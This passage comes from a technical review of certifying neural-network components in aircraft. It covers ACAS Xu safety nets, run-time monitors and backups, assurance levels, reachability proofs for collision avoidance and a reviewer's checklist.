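Each vertical exception takes about 280 bytes but could be packed into 17. The researchers estimate that this change would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain table. The horizontal networks alone would still be larger than their plain table. Each vertical network covers 75 times as many points as a horizontal one, so the method may work better on large tables. A full-size ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with the 53,792 that one horizontal network now covers, and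 nobody has yet demonstrated a safety net at that scale.

The guarantee of correct advice covers only the grid points. The original tables interpolate costs between points, while the safety net uses the advice from the nearest point. Bearings in the horizontal grid are 9° apart, so rounding can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5°, or about 1,500 ft sideways at a range of 19,000 ft. The 2021 design avoids this error because its proofs cover whole boxes.

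The paper argues that a safety net meets EASA's generalisation objective exactly, because the system has no error at any permitted input. EASA's draft Issue 03 splits that objective into a prediction made before testing and a check made afterwards. The paper says the exhaustive run satisfies the check, but theoretical bounds remain too loose for the prediction.

The applicant should repeat the run on the flight computer so that the results account for that computer's rounding. At 46 microseconds a point, the vertical grid would take about 28 minutes on the researchers' desktop processor.

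### False alarms, late switches and unsafe backups

A monitor that checks the network ten times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, interrupts a healthy network about once every 28 hours. If an interruption disables a function whose loss is a major failure condition, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows a false-alarm probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per check. Requiring three alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if they are independent, but it delays every genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds.

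A system can also switch back and forth between the network and the backup, which ASTM calls chattering. Designers usually prevent this with two thresholds. In the altitude example, the backup might take over at 706 ft and return control to the network only above 900 ft.

A correct monitor can still fail to keep an aircraft within its limit if the response takes too long. If the monitor and switch take three seconds instead of one and the trigger stays at 706 ft, the aircraft descends to 400 ft, 100 ft below its limit. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) concluded in *Final Report AFE 87* that Simplex monitoring could keep an aircraft adequately safe only if it can detect and intercept out-of-bounds behaviour within an acceptable delay.

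The backup can also be dangerous in some states. An aircraft flying forward at 300 ft per second and climbing at 50 ft per second gains one foot of height for every six feet forward, so a pull-up would take it into a hillside that rises one foot in four. The designers could add a turn as another backup, but then the monitor has to choose between the two, and ASTM requires a priority scheme for that choice.

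A backup's limited coverage can also remove the reason for using a network. Suppose a learned fuel gauge is accurate up to 15° nose-up, and its conventional backup works only up to 10°. Under F3269 the aircraft may not rely on the network above 10°, which is where it would have been most useful. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that if designers add a network to improve a capability, the backup may only approximate what the network does, so switching to the backup can itself affect safety. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the network's output, which designers normally prohibit, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Their work concerns autonomous systems such as self-driving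 cars.

### Failures that reach both the network and its monitor

A monitor cannot protect against a fault it shares with the network. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because its two inertial reference units ran identical software and both shut down on the same numeric overflow. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs.

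Shared inputs cause the same problem. If a learned gauge and its conventional check both read the same pitch sensor, a stuck sensor can make both wrong while they still agree. Separate sensors solve this, but they may be worse than the network's, and a poor sensor forces a wide tolerance. Some researchers therefore prefer to feed the monitor from the better sensors and accept the dependence. Fenn and colleagues warn against placing the monitor behind the network's pre-processing code, because that code would then need the monitor's assurance level.

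Networks that process camera images are harder to monitor, because the monitor has to recognise images unlike the training data, and many programs that do so are themselves learned. Another option is to substitute a worst-case value when the network reports high uncertainty. For a fuel gauge, that would be the lowest plausible fuel mass. This fails when the network reports low uncertainty for a wrong output, and *GURU* notes that reported uncertainty becomes less reliable when the data differ from the training data, which is when the check matters most.

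### Whether a monitor lets the network carry a lower level

The standards for conventional systems let designers develop the complex part of a function to Level C if a Level A monitor can catch its wrong output, even when that output could be catastrophic. This assumes that losing the function is less serious than a malfunction. If loss would also be catastrophic, the backup has to be Level A too.

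Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety. F3269 likewise presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a function with no development evidence. But if the function needs Level A, the surrounding monitors, switches and backups must meet Level A, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*.

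Fenn and colleagues, from BAE Systems, the University of York and a NASA contractor, are more doubtful. They write that under current processes, a network inside a Level A wrapper must still reach Level C. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. They think partitioning could meet the last requirement, but are unsure whether the others are feasible for a learned function.

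The network's own quality still matters when a monitor checks its output. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes an argument that simple, carefully developed software may be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure, and that an analyst can assign a probability to this. When applied to a monitor, the argument conservatively assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every error. Suppose the chance of imperfection is one in 10,000 and the analyst can treat it as independent of the network's error rate. If the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, an undetected error occurs at most once per 10 million hours. If it makes one every 10 hours, the bound rises to one per 100,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the backup always works and that "perfect" means perfect against the right requirements, so a monitor that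 correctly applies a wrong threshold is still imperfect.

The case for a lower level is strongest where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Height above the ground is easy to check, however complicated the autopilot. A monitor for a runway detector has to locate the runway, and a conventional system that could do this reliably might make the network unnecessary.

Safety nets do not qualify for a lower assurance level, although they contain a trusted table. Fenn and colleagues point out that only one channel handles each input, so nothing checks the network in flight at the points assigned to it. The network, the exceptions and the code that chooses between them therefore all need the function's full assurance level. For a collision-avoidance function above Level C, this puts the network above EASA's limit, even if it matches the table at every point assigned to it.

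Designers can also use the architecture to justify a lower assurance level only once. If the safety team has already lowered the fuel gauge's assurance level because an independent low-fuel warning would alert the crew, it cannot use a monitor inside the gauge to justify lowering the network's level further. EASA's ban on lower levels inside a learned constituent also applies.

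## Judging whether the aircraft is safe with the error that remains

A limit on a fuel gauge's error is useful by itself because the reading does not change the amount of fuel in the tanks. But the output of an autopilot or a collision-avoidance system moves the aircraft, which changes the system's next input, so each error can add to the effects of earlier ones. For these systems, engineers have to combine the bound on the component with a model of how the aircraft responds.

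### The same error in four control loops

Suppose a learned autopilot corrects its altitude once a second, and its network's error never moves the aircraft by more than 2 ft in that second. Let x be the deviation from the chosen altitude, a the share of the deviation that remains after one correction, and e the effect of the network's error:

next x = a × x + e, with e between −2 and 2 ft

If e always has the same sign, the deviation after n seconds is 2 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). A frozen network can produce errors of the same sign in steady cruise, because it receives nearly the same inputs every second.

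| Share of the deviation that remains, a | After 10 s | After 60 s | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 ft | 20 ft | 20 ft |
| 0.99 | 19 ft | 91 ft | 200 ft |
| 1 | 20 ft | 120 ft | No limit |
| 1.05 | 25 ft | 707 ft | No limit |

In the last row the aircraft drifts away faster than the autopilot corrects it. The aircraft stays well within the 65 ft that the FAA allows an autopilot in calm air when a = 0.9, but exceeds that limit after 40 seconds when a = 0.99. The network meets its own 2 ft limit in all four cases.

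Conversely, a large error can be harmless. If the network in the first loop makes a single 50 ft error, the resulting deviation shrinks to less than 5 ft within 22 seconds.

### Following every encounter forward

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined output bounds with a model of aircraft motion to check whether any encounter could end in a near mid-air collision. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. They built two simplified systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. In each, small neural networks replace a table of costs.

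For VerticalCAS the method had five steps:

1. Divide the possible encounters into 653,600 cells, each covering a small range of altitude difference, own vertical speed and time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
2. Use a verification tool, ReluVal, to list every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in each cell. This took 5.5 hours of processor time.
3. Mark as reachable all cells with 40 seconds left, when the system starts giving advice.
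4. For each reachable cell and each piece of advice possible there, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region. Also mark the cells where an intruder could appear from far above or below.
5. Repeat step 4 until it marks a collision cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

In one example cell, the intruder is 200 to 216 ft above an aircraft climbing at 0 to 2 ft per second. If the network advises a descent and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 ft per second squared, the altitude difference one second later is between 204.1 and 222.1 ft. If the network could also advise a climb somewhere in the cell, the calculation must include that case. Accelerating upward at the same rate gives a difference of 191.9 to 209.9 ft.

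The method treats advice that is possible at one point in a cell as possible throughout the cell, so it marks some cells that the aircraft cannot reach. If it marks no collision cell, the networks are safe under the model's assumptions, but a marked collision cell may be one that the aircraft cannot reach.

The researchers assumed that the intruder flies level and the pilot accelerates at close to a nominal value, such as 12.2 ft per second squared for an ordinary climb or descent. They then increased the allowed deviation from that value until the proof failed.

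| Allowed departure, ft per second squared | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Smallest separation once the reachable set settles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Proved safe |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Proved safe |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Proved safe |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Proved safe |
| 6 | 12 ft | None | Not proved |

With no departure allowed, the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation, so the guarantee has no time limit. This matters because two aircraft can fly one above the other indefinitely.

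These networks gave different advice from the table in about 5% of the states. They would have failed a requirement to match the table everywhere, although the analysis shows that the mismatches cannot cause a collision under its assumptions.

### Pilot delay, turns and the changes that restored safety

The proof failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, even with exact accelerations. Suppose an intruder is just above the aircraft and the network advises a descent. If the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, the aircraft passes above the intruder and the network then advises a climb. Because of the delay, the pilot can respond to each instruction just as it becomes wrong.

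Julian and Kochenderfer restored safety without changing the networks by adding a rule that counts reversals and repeats the previous advice when the network would reverse a second time. With this rule, no collision was reachable at a three-second pilot delay. A tighter bound on the networks' error would not have revealed the need for the rule, because the problem came from the timing of the pilot's response.

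HorizontalCAS was harder to analyse, needing 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time even with the speeds fixed at 200 ft per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The analysis proved a separation of 1,046 ft if the pilot turned at exactly the nominal rate and the intruder flew straight, but small departures made a collision reachable. The researchers therefore lowered the table's penalty for alerting and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often and stayed safe when turn rates differed from the assumed rates by up to 0.2° per second. This margin is still narrow, since the table's designers had assumed intruders that turn at up to 1° per second.

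Two other cases remained unproved. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the approximation let the intruder chase the other aircraft into a collision. When position measurements could be wrong by 5% of the range, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the advice could keep reversing. The researchers suggested penalising reversals here too, but did not report a proof with that change.

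The analysis also showed that the networks could still prevent a collision if the intruder started anywhere outside a circle extending 11,600 ft ahead of the aircraft and 2,000 ft behind it. Errors in advice given outside that circle therefore did not affect safety in the model. The proof failed for a circle extending only 10,000 ft ahead.

### Collisions among the ACAS Xu networks

The proofs about the 45 ACAS Xu networks mostly concern single decisions, such as whether a network advises a turn when an intruder approaches head-on. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks whether the whole sequence of decisions prevents collisions. Bak and Tran started from every possible collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the encounter could have begun with the aircraft out of range of each other. They rounded the positions,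 speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run the networks at grid points.

The researchers favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The program still found collisions, usually within a minute, and the researchers confirmed them by running the networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the advice turned it back into danger.

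Random simulation was a poor substitute. Batches of 1.5 million encounters contained an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In the second case, a single batch had about a 93% chance of containing no collisions.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But they checked for collisions only once per second of flight. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft per second could cross the 1,000-ft-wide collision circle between two checks, so the proof needs to cover continuous time before anyone relies on it.

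*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) covers the time between decisions. The calculation took 12 days and proved the ACAS Xu networks safe for 90.3% of the starting positions and headings, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude. It could not determine whether the other 9.7% are safe, and most of the difficult cases involve an intruder approaching from the left or right. The paper suggests switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state. A run-time monitor could then use the proof results to decide when to switch.

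They also argued that manufacturers should prove safety for the whole system instead of first setting limits for the network, because example data specify a network's behaviour only at the points they include. This approach suits collision avoidance, where a collision is easy to define, better than it suits a fuel gauge. The consequences of a fuel gauge's error depend on what the crew does with the reading, which is harder to model than an aircraft's turn.

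Worst-case analysis can also be too strict. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if a collision requires an extremely unlikely series of accelerations. The safety rules for catastrophic conditions instead limit their probability to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. An applicant could use reachability to find the dangerous sequences and then estimate their probability, but the estimate would need separate evidence about how pilots and intruders fly.

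### Proofs without a time limit

Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee covers all later times because their reachable set converged. Many closed-loop methods, including the recent one in *Closing the Loop* (2026), cover only a fixed number of steps, so a proof for 20 seconds does not show that the aircraft is safe after that.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removed the limit by using a control envelope, a rule that defines the safe actions in each state and can be proved safe without considering any network. The proof also identifies a set of states that the system never leaves while it obeys the rule, so engineers only have to check that the network's action obeys the rule at every state in that set.

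The robot that drives towards a wall is a simple example. Let p be its distance from the wall in metres and f(p) the speed that the network chooses for the next second, in metres per second. The rule is

f(p) ≤ p, for every p ≥ 0

If the network obeys the rule f(p) ≤ p, the next distance, p − f(p), is zero or more. The same argument applies to every later decision, so one check covers a journey of any length. The check needs no reference speed, because any speed the rule allows is acceptable. Engineers can tighten the rule to f(p) ≤ p − 0.25 to allow for rounding errors of up to 0.25 metres per second.

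Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, using an envelope that an earlier study had proved safe. They considered intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advice. The result depended on the previous advice.

| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb; do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute or more | Unsafe | 34,658 and 49,428 |
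| Strengthen the climb or descent to 1,500 ft per minute or more | Unsafe | 11,323 and 5,360 |
| Strengthen the climb or descent to 2,500 ft per minute or more | Unsafe | 7,846 and 5,259 |

In one counterexample, the network advised a climb and then a strong descent, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. A less complete search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even for the two safe cases.

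This does not contradict the VerticalCAS proof. The envelope method considers every state from which the rule could still prevent a collision, while Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters that their networks had handled from the start. Some counterexamples may therefore begin in states that the networks would have prevented. The two groups also used different networks and different assumptions about pilots. A reviewer should check the starting states before comparing a "proved safe" result with an "unsafe" one.

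The method needs a proved envelope. The largest network that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer verified had 270 ReLU units. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applied the approach to motorway driving, with braking power and reaction time that can vary within limits. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) could not do the same for a gliding drone, because no available tool could handle its flight dynamics and its network together over unlimited time. The researchers had to split the problem into two simpler ones, one that left out most of the dynamics and one that had a time limit.

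### Arguing from the evidence to the aircraft

Even a complete set of proofs and tests needs an argument that connects it to the safety of the aircraft. The FAA's Overarching Properties are meant to structure that argument. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the FAA began developing the properties in 2016. They are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance, so engineers have to refine them for each kind of product.

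The most detailed attempt for learned components is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report (DOT/FAA/TC-26/20) that does not state FAA policy. It sets out what a developer would have to show for each property.

| Property | Claim | What the developer of a network must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions |
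| Correctness | The product does what its definition says under those conditions | The trained network and the version on the aircraft's computer both meet the requirements, on data that the developers did not use in training |
| Innocuity | Any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect | The safety team has identified every failure condition of the component, and a requirement on it or on the equipment that receives its output deals with each one |

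Intent corresponds to validation, and correctness to verification. For innocuity, Paul and colleagues gave up looking for unnecessary groups of weights and considered harmful behaviour instead. A wrong answer to a normal but unfamiliar picture is expected from a network, but it counts as a failure condition if it could contribute to a failure of the aircraft.

Their example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The researchers assumed Level A, which is above EASA's present ceiling for learned components, to test the argument on a severe case.

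The evidence for the example is thin. The network learned from about 179,000 simulated pictures of one runway, all taken from the right wing, although the design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. On test pictures taken at night, its average squared error was four to six times as large as in other conditions. None of the listed requirements sets a limit on the error. The main one requires only that the system compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, so even a very inaccurate network would satisfy it.

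The protection against wrong estimates is also incomplete. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If two networks make the same mistake, which is plausible if they learned from the same pictures, the system will not announce a failure. The requirement does not give the length of a cycle, but at one cycle a second, an aircraft rolling at 100 knots and pointing 3° off the centre line would move about 88 ft sideways in ten cycles, enough to leave a 150 ft wide runway.

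An announcement also leaves the aircraft without steering data, and the safety assessment classifies that loss as catastrophic too. The design therefore needs a pilot who can take over in time, or another means of steering. Paul and colleagues chose the three networks as a simple illustration and say that other solutions exist, so these gaps are weaknesses of the example more than of the method.

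The researchers raise several doubts about the method. Operating conditions for such systems are usually unbounded, so a network could always meet a normal input unlike its training data. The innocuity argument depends on having identified every failure condition, which is hard to prove for a system in the real world. The researchers also leave open how to define an abnormal picture for the input filter, how to measure whether data represent a complex set of conditions, and how to assign a network a failure probability like a sensor's.

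### A reviewer's checklist

The order of these checks matters, because a flawless proof is worthless if the limit or the range is wrong.

1. Where did the limit come from? Trace it to a regulation or a failure condition, and for a component in a control loop, to an analysis of that loop. The check has failed if nobody can say what happens to the aircraft when the error exceeds the limit, or if someone set the limit after seeing how well the network performed.
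2. Which input range does the evidence cover? Compare the range in the proof or test with the ranges in the requirement, in the code that clips the inputs, and in flight records. A mismatch is a failure, such as a proof for level-flying intruders in support of a system that will also meet climbing ones.
3. What is the reference? Ask what the engineers compared the output with, and how far that reference can be from the truth. It is a bad sign if the same model produced both the training data and the test answers, with no independent measurement of either.
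4. Did the developers prove the bound or sample it? For a proof, ask which regions the solver left unresolved. For a sample, ask how many draws were independent and how many networks the developers tried. If the "maximum error" is just the largest error seen in testing, the claim has failed.
5. Which hardware does the result apply to? Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in 32-bit arithmetic, where raising the input slightly above 15 lowers the output. They also tested eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, and on average the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% and wrong ones for 3%. A reviewer should therefore reject a claim that rests only on a run of such a tool, or on results from the training computer with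 no bound on the difference from the flight computer.
6. What happens outside the range? Ask what the software does with an invalid or unfamiliar input, how soon it does it, and who or what controls the aircraft afterwards. The answer is inadequate if the backup works only inside the same range, or if it depends on a pilot who would have less time to react than the safety analysis assumes.
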